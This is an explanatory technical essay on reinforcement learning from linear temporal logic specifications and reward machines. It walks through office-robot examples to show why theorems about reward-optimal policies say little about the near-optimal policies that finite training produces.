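# Why guarantees about optimal policies say little about the policies training finds

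## Policies, rewards and written specifications

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts, its environment responds, and the result is scored with a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to increase the total reward. Reinforcement learning played a central part in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and in training large language models.

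Choosing a reward is hard because the designer has to express the desired behaviour as numbers attached to single moves. One line of research therefore starts from a specification, a precise written statement of which behaviour is acceptable, and converts it into a reward using a method with a proven guarantee. The usual theorem is that a policy that maximises the reward also maximises the chance of meeting the specification. Training rarely finds such a policy. Whether the theorem implies anything about the learned policy, the one training has reached when it stops, depends on details that need exact definitions.

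### Markov decision processes

The standard model of an agent in its environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and a transition function P(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know P and can only act and observe what happens.

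*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy office building as its running example. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a robot moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time, on a grid 12 squares wide and 9 high. Some squares contain a coffee machine, the mail, an office, or a decoration that breaks if the robot rolls over it. The states are the 108 squares and the actions are the four moves. Each move takes the robot in the chosen direction. If the robot's wheels slipped one time in ten, the states and actions would be the same, but the transition function would be different.

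A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Suppose the robot starts on square (4,6), the office is two squares below it on (4,4), and the robot earns a reward of 1 on the move that reaches the office and 0 on every other move. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counted for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum finite when a run goes on forever, and it makes early rewards worth more than late ones. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes down twice earns a return of 0.9. A robot that first steps left and back again reaches the office on its fourth move and earns 0.9³ = 0.729. (Some work replaces the discounted sum by the average reward per step over the long run.)

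The value of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the runs it might produce. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value, and ε-optimal, or near-optimal, if its value is within ε of the highest achievable. The straight route is optimal for this task. The route with the detour has a value 0.171 lower, so it is ε-optimal for ε = 0.2 but not for ε = 0.1. Both definitions also apply to scores other than the return, such as the probability of meeting a specification.

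### How training changes a policy

Q-learning works through estimates of how good each action is. For every state s and action a it keeps a number Q(s, a), an estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After each move, from s to s′ with reward r, it corrects one of these numbers:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate, α, sets the size of the correction. Let every estimate start at 0 and let α be 0.5. When the robot first steps down into the office from (4,5), the estimate for that move rises to 0.5. On the next trip, the estimate for moving down from (4,6) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, because that move leads to (4,5), where the highest estimate is now 0.5. The true values are 1 and 0.9, and the estimates approach them over repeated trips. The policy changes with the estimates, because in each state the robot takes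 the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random action to keep exploring. Toro Icarte and colleagues restate the classical result that this procedure converges to an optimal policy in the limit, as long as the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

Policy-gradient training directly adjusts the parameters θ of a formula that gives the policy's action probabilities. After the agent completes a run, training shifts θ by α G ∇ log π(a|s, θ) for each action a that the agent took in a state s. Here α sets the step size, G is the return that followed the action, and the gradient ∇ log π(a|s, θ) points in the direction that makes the action more probable. Most versions first subtract a typical return from G, so that actions with better-than-usual results become more likely and the others less likely. Each update is a small step from the current policy toward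 higher return, and the procedure does not compare that policy with distant alternatives. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) covers two later relatives of the method, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), among its algorithms for training language models.

The Q-learning example used a table with one entry for each state-action pair. The office floor needs 108 × 4 = 432 entries, and changing one leaves the other 431 unchanged. A robot that sees through a camera has far too many possible states for a table. Its designers instead use a function approximator, a formula with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, that computes the estimates or the action probabilities from a description of the state. The states share these parameters, so each update also changes the results for states the robot did not visit. This sharing makes learning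 possible in large problems, but it removes the convergence guarantee, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note for the neural-network version of Q-learning.

### Linear temporal logic

It is easy to write a reward for a robot reaching the office, but harder to assign rewards to single moves that express "fetch a coffee, take it to the office, and never break anything on the way". Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements like this. Computer scientists first used it in the 1970s to specify how programs behave. Its basic units are propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "coffee" (the robot is at a coffee machine) or "decoration" (the robot is on a decoration). A labelling function gives the set of propositions that are true at each step. A run of the robot therefore produces a sequence of these sets, called labels, and an LTL formula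 is true or false of the whole infinite sequence.

The operator G means "always". The formula G ¬decoration, where ¬ is "not", is true of a run in which the robot never touches a decoration. F means "eventually", so F office is true if the robot reaches the office at some point, however late. G F mail is true if the robot visits the mail infinitely often, so that at every moment another visit still lies ahead. The order matters, since F G mail is true only if the robot at some point reaches the mail and stays there for good. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that some textbook control problems fit this language naturally. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is F G up.

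LTL has two more temporal operators, X for "at the next step" and U for "until", and formulas can contain other formulas. The two-step coffee errand is F (coffee ∧ F office), where ∧ means "and". This formula holds if the robot is at a coffee machine at some point and, from then on, eventually reaches the office. For errands that end, a variant of LTL applies to finite runs, and *Do It for HER* (2026) starts from this variant.

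When the environment or the policy involves chance, the same policy may satisfy a formula on one run and violate it on the next. The natural score for a policy is then its satisfaction probability, the probability that a run under the policy makes the formula true. A policy is optimal for the specification if no other policy has a higher satisfaction probability, but it can still violate the specification. For example, if the wheels slip and the only way to the office is a narrow gap between two decorations, the best achievable probability might be 0.6, and an optimal policy would then fail 40% of the time.

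### Automata and the product process

A formula concerns a whole run, but the agent has to choose one move at a time. An automaton connects the two by using its current state to record the run's progress towards satisfying the formula. It has finitely many states, and at each step it reads one label, which determines its next state. Three states are enough for the coffee errand: q₀ (no coffee yet), q₁ (has coffee) and q₂ (delivered). A label containing "coffee" moves the automaton from q₀ to q₁, and a label containing "office" moves it from q₁ to q₂. It then stays in q₂.

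Since runs may be infinite, the automaton needs a rule for accepting them. The usual rule is the Büchi condition: some states are marked as accepting, and the automaton accepts a run if it visits them infinitely often. In the errand, q₂ is accepting, and reaching it once is enough because the automaton never leaves. The automaton for G ¬decoration stays in an accepting state until the first breakage, then moves to a non-accepting state it can never leave. The automaton for G F mail enters its accepting state each time it reads "mail" and leaves it at the next label without "mail".

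No deterministic automaton with this rule recognises "eventually always" formulas such as F G mail. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) therefore uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which can jump from its initial part to its accepting part without reading a label, but cannot return. For F G mail, the jump is a guess that the robot will not leave the mail again. The policy chooses when to jump, as an extra action alongside the four moves.

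The automaton also supplies memory, which the policy lacks. Parac and colleagues give an example in which the robot starts on (4,6), a coffee machine is on (3,6), and the office is again on (4,4). The moves left, right, down, down complete the errand, and no shorter route exists. On this route the robot is on (4,6) twice, and it has to go left the first time and down the second. A policy that depends only on the current square cannot do both reliably. A reward that depends only on squares and moves cannot represent the errand either, because entering the office should earn 1 if the robot has coffee and 0 if it doesn't. The task therefore depends on history, which makes it non-Markovian relative to the squares.

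The remedy is to use a product process, in which each state is a pair (s, q) of a square and an automaton state. The errand has 108 × 3 = 324 such pairs. After each move, the square changes according to P, and the automaton state changes according to the label of the new square. The next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, so the product is also a Markov decision process, and an ordinary policy over pairs can choose "left" at ((4,6), q₀) and "down" at ((4,6), q₁). Satisfying the formula now means visiting accepting pairs infinitely often, and *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) builds its rewards on this reduction. None of this requires knowing P. The robot moves in the real or simulated building while a program updates the automaton and, as Hau and Abate stress, computes pairs only as needed.

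### Reward machines

Like such an automaton, a reward machine reads labels and moves between finitely many states, but it outputs rewards instead of accepting or rejecting the run. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it as having a finite set U of states, an initial state u₀, a set of terminal states at which the task ends, a function that maps the current machine state and label to the next machine state, and a function that determines the reward given in each machine state. In the simplest kind, the reward is a single number determined by the machine state and the label.

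Their machine for the coffee errand has two states, u₀ for "no coffee yet" and u₁ for "carrying coffee", plus a terminal state that ends the task. Getting coffee moves the machine from u₀ to u₁ with reward 0. Reaching the office without breaking a decoration then ends the task with reward 1. Breaking a decoration in either state ends the task with reward 0. If nothing relevant happens on a step, the machine stays in its current state and the reward is 0. The robot therefore gets the reward of 1 only if it delivers the coffee without breaking anything first. With γ = 0.9, the four-move route is optimal, with a return of 0.729.

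Pairing squares with machine states makes this reward Markovian, just as it did for the automaton. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that every policy over these pairs has the same expected return in the original task as in the product process. They also note that a reward machine with a single state is an ordinary reward function. Larger machines can handle sequences, loops and conditions, but not unlimited counting, so no reward machine can reward the robot only when it has visited the mail exactly as often as the office.

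A designer can derive a reward machine from an LTL formula or write one by hand. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) accordingly counts reward machines among the forms a specification can take. A handwritten machine may have no separate formula to check it against.

### From the designer's wish to the learned policy

A designer writes a specification of what they want, chooses a reward whose optimal policy should meet that specification, and trains a policy with that reward. Any of these three steps can fail even if the other two succeed.

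A person first has to write the right formula. Someone who wants coffee brought to the office might write F coffee ∧ F office, which is also true if the robot goes to the office before getting the coffee. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) gives evidence that such mistakes are common. Over two years and four rounds of study, researchers and learners translated between LTL and English and matched formulas to particular runs. They made the most errors when translating from English to LTL, which is what a designer has to do. The labels can also be wrong. Parac and colleagues point out that in a real robot the labelling function is a sensor or an AI model, and rarely perfect. If the camera mistakes a water cooler for a coffee machine, the automaton advances and the formula counts as met even though there is no coffee in the office.

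The theorems concern the translation from specification to reward. Alur and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to turn the formula into an automaton, form the product process, attach rewards to its transitions, and run a standard algorithm such as Q-learning. They call a translation between specifications optimality-preserving if, for every possible transition function, every policy that is optimal for the new specification, here a reward, is also optimal for the original one. The definition covers every transition function because whoever constructs the reward does not know the real one.

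Suppose the designer's formula is F (coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration, the reward comes from the machine just drawn, and the robot keeps moving after the delivery. A robot that delivers the coffee in four moves and then flattens a decoration still receives 0.729, because the machine gives no reward or penalty after it reaches the dot. That policy is optimal for the reward, but it violates the formula on every run. Several published reward designs have proofs that rule out this type of failure.

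Even a correct proof of this kind relates only the policies that are optimal for the reward to those that are optimal for the specification, and places no condition on any other policy. Whether training finds an optimal policy for the reward depends on the training algorithm, which needs its own guarantee. Tabular Q-learning has one, and the two results together show that it would converge to a policy that is optimal for the specification if training continued forever. They do not show what the policy does when training stops after a finite time. If its expected return on the coffee errand is then 0.728 and the optimum is 0.729, the policy is not optimal, and the translation theorem does not apply to it.

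## Reward designs proved correct at the optimum

### Optimality preservation and equal returns

The condition that Alur and colleagues place on an optimality-preserving translation is an inclusion between two sets of policies. Let Π_opt(M, φ) stand for the set of policies that are optimal for a specification φ in an environment M, and let φ′ be the reward or other specification that replaces φ. A program must be able to compute φ′ from the states, the actions, the starting state, the labels and φ, and for every transition function P,

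Π_opt(M, φ′) ⊆ Π_opt(M, φ).

The reverse inclusion can fail. If φ is F office, the robot's straight route and its detour both satisfy φ with probability 1, but discounting gives the detour a lower return, so the detour is optimal for φ but not for the reward. This is harmless because the designer needs only one good policy. The inclusion also does not constrain how the policies outside Π_opt(M, φ′) compare with one another. A translation can be optimality-preserving even if some policy earns 99% of the highest return and satisfies φ with probability 0.

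Agents often train in a modified environment, such as the product process, and Alur and colleagues extend the definition to cover this. A reduction may change the environment as well as the specification if a program can simulate the changed environment by calling the original one, without knowing P. The reduction also needs a function f that turns each policy for the changed environment into a policy for the original. The reduction is optimality-preserving if f maps every optimal policy for the changed task to an optimal policy for the original task.

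The product of an environment with a reward machine is a reduction of this kind. It leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged, so it preserves the ranking of all policies, and a policy within 0.01 of the optimum in the product is also within 0.01 of it in the original. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) use the product to prove that Q-learning converges for machines that test the raw state (for example, whether x is greater than 3) and need no labels. The classical theorem applies to the product if every state-action pair is visited infinitely often, rewards are bounded, and the learning rates αₜ satisfy the conditions that Σαₜ is infinite and Σαₜ² is finite.

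The equality applies only to the return computed from the machine's own rewards. The robot that flattens a decoration after delivering the coffee still earns the maximum return in the product. Whether a high return means that the run satisfied a formula depends on how the designer translated the formula into rewards, and past translations from LTL have contained errors.

### Paying for every accepting visit

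Once the designer has a Büchi automaton for the formula, an obvious reward is 1 for each visit to an accepting state, but this reward fails on simple tasks. Suppose the formula is G F mail and the robot can walk forever around a circuit of ten squares, one of which has the mail. It can also jump across a gap to a ledge where it is next to the mail at every step, but half of its jumps end in a pit with no way out. The circuit satisfies the formula with probability 1, and the jump satisfies it with probability 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the circuit has a return of about 10 and the jump has a return of about 50. A larger γ increases both returns and keeps their ratio near five to one.

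Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) make a similar comparison in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* to show that the frequency of accepting visits is the wrong thing to maximise. Omega-regular specifications are those that automata on infinite runs can recognise, and they include everything LTL can express.

*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) introduced the earliest scheme for learning such specifications without a model of the environment. The scheme uses a different automaton, a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has a list of pairs (Gᵢ, Bᵢ) of state sets. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits Gᵢ infinitely often and Bᵢ only finitely often. The scheme defines one reward function per pair, positive in Gᵢ, negative in Bᵢ and 0 elsewhere. It trains a policy for each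 pair and then checks which of these policies satisfies the formula.

They proved that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for some pair, with γ close enough to 1 and a large enough penalty, any algorithm that maximises the discounted reward will find such a policy. For formulas that no policy can satisfy with probability 1, they gave case studies, including one on traffic signals, but no proof.

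Hahn and colleagues showed that the method can miss optimal policies even where the theorem was supposed to apply. This can happen, for example, when the formula is F G mail ∨ F G office, where ∨ means "or", and a lift takes the robot at random to a floor with only the mail or one with only the office, with no way back. A policy that goes to whichever target is on its floor and stays there satisfies the formula with probability 1. The automaton has one pair for the mail and one for the office. Under the mail pair's reward, every square on the office floor carries the same penalty, so all behaviour there, even endless wandering, has the same return. The office pair's reward has the same defect on the mail floor. For either reward, some optimal policy therefore violates the formula half the time, whatever the values of γ and the penalty.

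### Making infinitely many visits worth exactly one

Hahn and colleagues proposed a remedy that uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has no states that a run must eventually avoid. After each visit to an accepting state, the run ends with probability 1 − λ, where λ is slightly below 1, and otherwise continues. The agent's score is the probability that its run ends this way. The training program can make this random choice itself, so the reduction does not require knowledge of P.

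A run that would make n accepting visits ends with probability 1 − λⁿ. If the visits never stop, the run ends with probability 1, however far apart they are. On the mail task, the circuit now scores 1 and the jump 0.5, which are the correct values. Runs that violate the specification can still earn reward. With λ = 0.99, a run that makes 20 accepting visits before falling into the pit contributes 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18. With λ = 0.999, it contributes about 0.02. The score is therefore never below the satisfaction probability, and it approaches that probability as λ approaches 1. The drawback is that the reward becomes sparse. With λ = 0.999, the agent has to make 1,000 accepting visits on average before it receives any.

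Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) pay out the expected result of the random draw at each visit. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, give the scheme in a compact form with two discount factors, γ_B < γ ≤ 1:

- in an accepting state, the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B;
- in any other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ.

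If γ = 1, a run with n visits to accepting states earns (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + … + γ_Bⁿ⁻¹) = 1 − γ_Bⁿ, which is the formula from the random-ending scheme with γ_B in place of λ. If γ is below 1, every non-accepting step also discounts later rewards, so satisfying runs earn less than 1.

This loss depends on both factors. The robot on the circuit passes through nine squares without mail before each visit, so its value V satisfies V = γ⁹(1 − γ_B + γ_B V). With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, V is about 0.92, well above the jump's value of 0.5. With γ = 0.998, V is about 0.35, and the optimal policy is to jump. Both factors have to approach 1, and γ has to do so much faster than γ_B.

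Alur and colleagues prove that an agent can get the same effect with a single discount factor, γ_max, the largest of those in use. In each state s, the program ends the run with probability 1 − γ(s)/γ_max and multiplies any reward it gives by γ_max/γ(s). This leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. Discounting a state more heavily is therefore equivalent to making the run more likely to end there, which explains why the random ending and the two discount factors give such similar formulas.

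Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, add a counter to the product process. It records how many accepting visits the run has made, up to a cap K, and the reward for a visit may depend on the count. If a visit earns r, the discount factor at that point is 1 − r. With γ = 1 elsewhere, the total is

r₁ + (1 − r₁)r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)r₃ + … = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

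If the visits go on forever, the product on the right shrinks to 0, so a satisfying run again earns exactly 1, no matter how the designer spreads the reward over the early visits. With K = 0, every visit earns the same amount, U, and the scheme is the same as Bozkurt and colleagues' with γ_B = 1 − U.

Being able to vary the reward helps when early successes are misleading. One test grid has a row of easily reached accepting states that ends in a dead end, and lasting success requires passing through a gate that opens at random. With K = 10 and rewards that grow with the count, the first few visits earn little and the agent keeps exploring. On this grid, training converged faster and more steadily with the counter than with three older schemes.

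### Why a threshold exists

For each of these schemes, a theorem shows that every reward-optimal policy also maximises the satisfaction probability if the parameters are close enough to 1.

A deterministic memoryless policy on the product process assigns one action to each pair of environment state and automaton state. The coffee errand has 324 pairs and four moves, so there are 4³²⁴ such policies, roughly 10¹⁹⁵. Both the highest return and the highest satisfaction probability occur among these policies. Since there are finitely many of them, their satisfaction probabilities take finitely many values. The gap Δ = p* − p₂ between the highest value, p*, and the next value below it, p₂, is therefore positive.

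As the parameters approach 1 in the right way, each policy's return approaches its satisfaction probability. Because there are finitely many policies, the error is eventually less than Δ/2 for all of them at once. Every policy that is not optimal for the formula then has a return below p₂ + Δ/2 = p* − Δ/2, and every policy that is optimal for it has a return above p* − Δ/2. So whichever of these policies has the highest return must be optimal for the formula.

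The argument establishes that a threshold exists without computing it. To compute it, one would need Δ and the error for each policy, and both depend on P. Suppose the formula is F office and the robot can take a corridor with a loose floorboard, which leads straight to the office nine times out of ten and traps the robot for good otherwise. Or it can walk to a jammed door in one move and push, and the door opens onto the office with probability q at each push. The corridor satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and the door with probability 1. With a reward of 1 for arriving, the corridor has a return of 0.9, and the door has a return of

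qγ / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

The door has the higher return only if γ is greater than 1/(1 + q/9). The scheme with two discount factors gives the same threshold, which is 0.989 when q is 0.1 and 0.99988 when q is 0.001. In the second case, γ = 0.99 gives the door a return of only 0.09. The designer has to choose γ before training, without knowing q.

Shao and Kwiatkowska come closest to a usable rule. Their proof uses three quantities for a policy: C₁, the expected number of accepting visits before a permanent failure; C₂, the expected number of non-accepting states it passes through before reaching a part of the process where it succeeds forever; and N, the expected number of steps between accepting visits once it is there. It is then enough to cap the reward per visit at U = 1/C₁ and set γ = 1 − 1/(C₁N + C₂). For the grid with the random gate, C₁ and C₂ are at most about 10 and N is 1, which gives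 U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95.

For an unknown environment, the paper proposes bounds of |S|/p_min for C₁ and C₂ and |S| for N, where |S| is the number of states and p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability. For the 108-square office with wheels that slip one time in ten, this gives U ≈ 0.0009 and γ ≈ 0.99999. These bounds are too small for some environments. Suppose a robot must pass through a row of ten doors, each of which opens half the time and otherwise sends it back to the start. It needs 2,046 door attempts on average to get through, while |S|/p_min is 22. The true requirement is therefore stricter than the bounds imply, and the designer still has to know p_min.

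In practice, people pick a large value and hope that it is large enough. Shao and Kwiatkowska used U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 in all their main experiments. One was a 64-square frozen lake where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Their general bounds would require U ≈ 0.005 and γ ≈ 0.9999 there, but the agent still found the optimal policy, so the bounds can be much stricter than necessary. On the grid with the gate, however, raising U to 0.5 or lowering γ to 0.9 stopped the algorithm from converging to the optimal policy. Both problems were small enough for a program to compute the learned policy's exact satisfaction probability and reveal a bad choice of U or γ.

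For the same problem, *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) uses an automaton with several accepting sets and a memory of which sets the run has visited recently. This makes rewards less sparse, but the optimality result again needs a discount factor "sufficiently close to one". Shao's later thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2025), still lists choosing these parameters as an obstacle to using existing methods.

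Summaries of the field sometimes leave out the condition on which a guarantee depends. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Mungojerrie*, describe software for testing reward schemes. They warn that the Rabin-based reward may produce sub-optimal strategies, but say that all the other automaton-based schemes in the tool guarantee that maximising the expected return maximises the satisfaction probability. For the schemes with λ or two discount factors, this is true only when those parameters are past a threshold that the user does not know.

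### Setting a discount factor to exactly one

With two discount factors, setting γ to 1 removes part of the problem. Steps between accepting visits are then not discounted, and only γ_B still has to be close enough to 1. Several later papers allow this choice, including the one by Shao and Kwiatkowska. The returns are well defined and the optimality theorem still holds, but the equations that Q-learning relies on may no longer determine those returns.

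These are the Bellman equations, which relate the value of each state to the values of its successors. For a fixed policy they are

V(s) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B · (average of V over the next states), if s is accepting;

V(s) = γ · (average of V over the next states), otherwise.

Xuan and colleagues give an example with three states. From the starting state, action α leads to an accepting state and action β to a non-accepting one, and the run then stays in that state forever. The equation for the accepting state is V = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V, whose only solution is 1. With γ = 1, the equation for the non-accepting state is V = V, which is true for every number. The true value is 0, because a run that stays there never receives any reward. But 2 is also a solution, and with that value β looks better than α.

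An ordinary training run can reach such a wrong solution. Designers often start a Q-table with high estimates to encourage exploration. If every entry starts at 2, each update for the non-accepting state adds α(0 + 2 − 2) = 0, where α is the learning rate, so the estimate stays at 2. The estimate for the accepting state falls to 1, and the agent settles on the action that is certain to violate the formula.

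Xuan and colleagues prove that the true values are the only solution if γ is below 1. If γ = 1, they are the only solution provided that the values are 0 throughout every rejecting bottom component, which is a set of non-accepting states that a run never leaves once it enters. Imposing this condition directly requires knowing which states those are, and that depends on which transitions are possible. A γ below 1 ensures uniqueness without the condition but brings back the problem of the unknown threshold for γ.

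### What no discounted reward can achieve

Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward can avoid the threshold altogether, even for formulas as simple as F office. They construct a set of states, actions and labels for which every combination of reward machine and discount factor below 1 fails under some transition function.

The corridor and the jammed door illustrate the proof. Suppose a fixed reward machine, with rewards between 0 and 1, and a fixed discount factor γ preserve optimality under every transition function. Consider first the case where the corridor always leads to the office and the door never opens. The corridor must then have the higher return, by some margin ε. Rewards from step t onwards add at most γᵗ/(1 − γ) to any return, so for a large enough t they add at most ε/2.

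If the door instead opens with a probability so small that the robot is almost certainly still pushing at step t, the return from choosing the door can rise by little more than ε/2, and the corridor still has the higher return. This remains true if the floorboard also traps the robot on a tiny fraction of its trips, even though the door then leads to the office with probability 1 and the corridor with a probability below 1. The machine therefore does not preserve optimality.

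The proof doesn't depend on the machine having finitely many states, so it also rules out rewards that are arbitrary functions of the whole history. A small change to the proof gives the same result for safety formulas such as G ¬decoration. These results are consistent with the theorems about λ and the two discount factors, because the threshold in those theorems may depend on P, whereas an optimality-preserving translation has to fix the reward, including its discount factor, before P is known.

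### Average rewards

The obstacle in the proof is that discounting shrinks later rewards. The average reward per step over an infinite run does not. For F office, a machine can give a reward of 0 until the robot reaches the office and 1 on every step from then on. A run that reaches the office has a long-run average of 1, however late it arrives, and any other run has an average of 0. Every policy's expected average therefore equals its probability of satisfying the formula, so the translation ranks all policies correctly and has no parameter to tune. For safety formulas, the machine gives 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards. Alur and colleagues prove both cases.

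They also prove that this approach fails for G F mail if the machine reads only labels. In such a machine, a cycle in which the robot sees mail at every step must have a higher average reward than a cycle in which it never does, because otherwise failure would earn at least as much average reward as success in some environment. A finite machine has finitely many simple cycles, so there is a smallest margin, ε, between the two types. If the robot goes without mail for long enough, sees it once, and repeats this forever, the run satisfies the formula, but its average reward is within ε/2 of the average for a run with no mail. A gamble that leads to constant mail with a probability just below 1, and to failure otherwise, has a higher average reward than this run but a lower probability of satisfying the formula.

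That left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could succeed. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that it can. Their machines read the states and actions of each transition as well as its labels, so the two results are compatible.

For some tasks, rewards must depend on memory of earlier transitions. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. If rewards depend only on the current transition, a car that visits once in an infinite run has the same average reward as a car that never visits. Le and colleagues point out that this holds even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities.

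Their construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. In the product process, the agent can stay inside some sets of states forever, and it satisfies the formula if it keeps visiting every state in the set. The machine specifies one action for each state in such a set, chosen so that the agent keeps returning to accepting states. It gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent follows these actions, and 0 forever after the first deviation. Rewarding every step inside the set would not be enough. If the task is to visit a certain state infinitely often, for example, the agent may be able to stay in a different state of the set and collect full reward without ever satisfying the formula.

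If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine has to record the ones the agent has encountered so far. It prescribes actions from this record and revises them when a new transition appears, which can make an agent that has deviated eligible for reward again. Because the machine may need a different state for every possible record, its size is exponential. In the coffee errand, each of the 324 × 4 combinations of pair and move could in principle lead to any of 108 squares, which makes 139,968 conceivable transitions. A record can be any collection of these that a run could produce.

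The proof uses two inequalities. No policy's average reward exceeds its own satisfaction probability, and for every policy there is another whose average reward is at least the first policy's satisfaction probability. The two maxima are therefore equal, and a policy that attains the maximum average reward also attains the maximum satisfaction probability. Le and colleagues note that the same inequalities make the translation robust, in that a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability.

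This is the strongest translation result of the group, but it shifts the difficulty to the learning algorithm. Standard average-reward methods are proved to converge only in certain environments, typically communicating ones, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The product of an environment with an automaton or a reward machine often lacks this property. In the coffee errand, for instance, the automaton cannot go back from "delivered" to "no coffee yet".

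Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, deal with this by restricting the specifications to absolute liveness formulas, whose truth does not change when any finite stretch of behaviour is added to the start of a run. G F mail is one, but G ¬decoration is not, since a single breakage at the start makes it false. The class therefore excludes any requirement that the agent never do something. For absolute liveness formulas, they construct reward machines whose product with a communicating environment is also communicating. An average-reward version of Q-learning then converges to an optimal policy without ever resetting the environment.

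Le and colleagues allow all LTL formulas and use a different algorithm, which solves a sequence of discounted problems. In round k = 1, 2, 3, …, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, and an existing method returns a policy within 1/k of optimal for that discount factor, except with probability 1/k². Since the sum of 1/k² over all rounds is finite, the method fails in only finitely many rounds, with probability 1. Eventually the discount factor passes the unknown threshold and the tolerance becomes small enough. From some round k₀ onwards, every policy the algorithm returns is therefore exactly optimal for the average reward, and so for the formula.

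The value of k₀ depends on the transition probabilities, and the algorithm does not indicate when it has reached that round. So Le and colleagues claim only learning in the limit, and cite a proof by Alur and colleagues that no algorithm can bound the number of samples in advance for LTL formulas in general. A designer who stops the algorithm at round 1,000 has a policy that is nearly optimal for a discount factor of 0.999, but cannot tell from the theorem whether 1,000 is more or less than k₀.

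## Why a nearly optimal policy can violate the specification

### Robust translations

After finite training, a designer can usually hope only for a policy whose return is close to the best achievable. An optimality-preserving translation guarantees nothing about that policy. The designer needs a stronger property, which Alur and colleagues call robustness. A translation is robust if, for every environment and every ε > 0, there is an ε′ > 0 such that every policy whose return is within ε′ of the best achievable also has a satisfaction probability within ε of the best achievable.

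Every robust translation preserves optimality. A policy that is optimal for the reward is within ε′ of the best return for every ε′. It is therefore within ε of the best satisfaction probability for every ε, so it is optimal for the specification. But a translation can preserve optimality without being robust, and an environment with two actions is enough to show this.

### A leak of one in 100,000

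Suppose a robot must stay inside a safe region forever, which is written as the formula G safe. At each step it chooses between two actions. Action A always keeps it inside, while action B lets it slip out with probability p = 0.00001. Once out, it cannot return. The reward is 1 for each step inside and 0 for each step outside.

A robot that always chooses A has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). A robot that always chooses B is still inside after t steps with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, so its return is

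1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.99, these returns are 100 for A and about 99.90 for B. A stays inside forever with probability 1 and B with probability 0, because 0.99999ᵗ shrinks to 0 as t grows. B therefore earns 99.9% of the highest return but has the lowest possible probability of satisfying the specification.

Grand-Clément and Petrik prove in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) that every finite Markov decision process has a discount factor above which all discounted-optimal policies are also optimal in the long run. In this environment every discount factor is high enough, because any use of B lowers the return. A near-optimal policy still violates the specification, even though the reward preserves optimality.

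As the previous section explained, discounting by 0.99 has the same effect as ending the run with probability 0.01 after each step. The ratio 99.90/100 is the probability that B keeps the robot inside for a run of this random length, about 100 steps on average. A leak of one in 100,000 rarely shows up in 100 steps. With γ = 0.999999 the average run lasts about a million steps, and B falls far behind:

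| Discount factor | Return of A | Return of B | B as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.90 | 99.9% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 9,091 | 90.9% |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 90,909 | 9.1% |

B earns roughly 1/(1 + p/(1 − γ)) of the highest return, so its share depends on how p compares with 1 − γ. If the leak probability p is one in a billion instead, B again earns 99.9% of the highest return at γ = 0.999999. To separate the two actions clearly, the designer has to make 1 − γ much smaller than p without knowing p.

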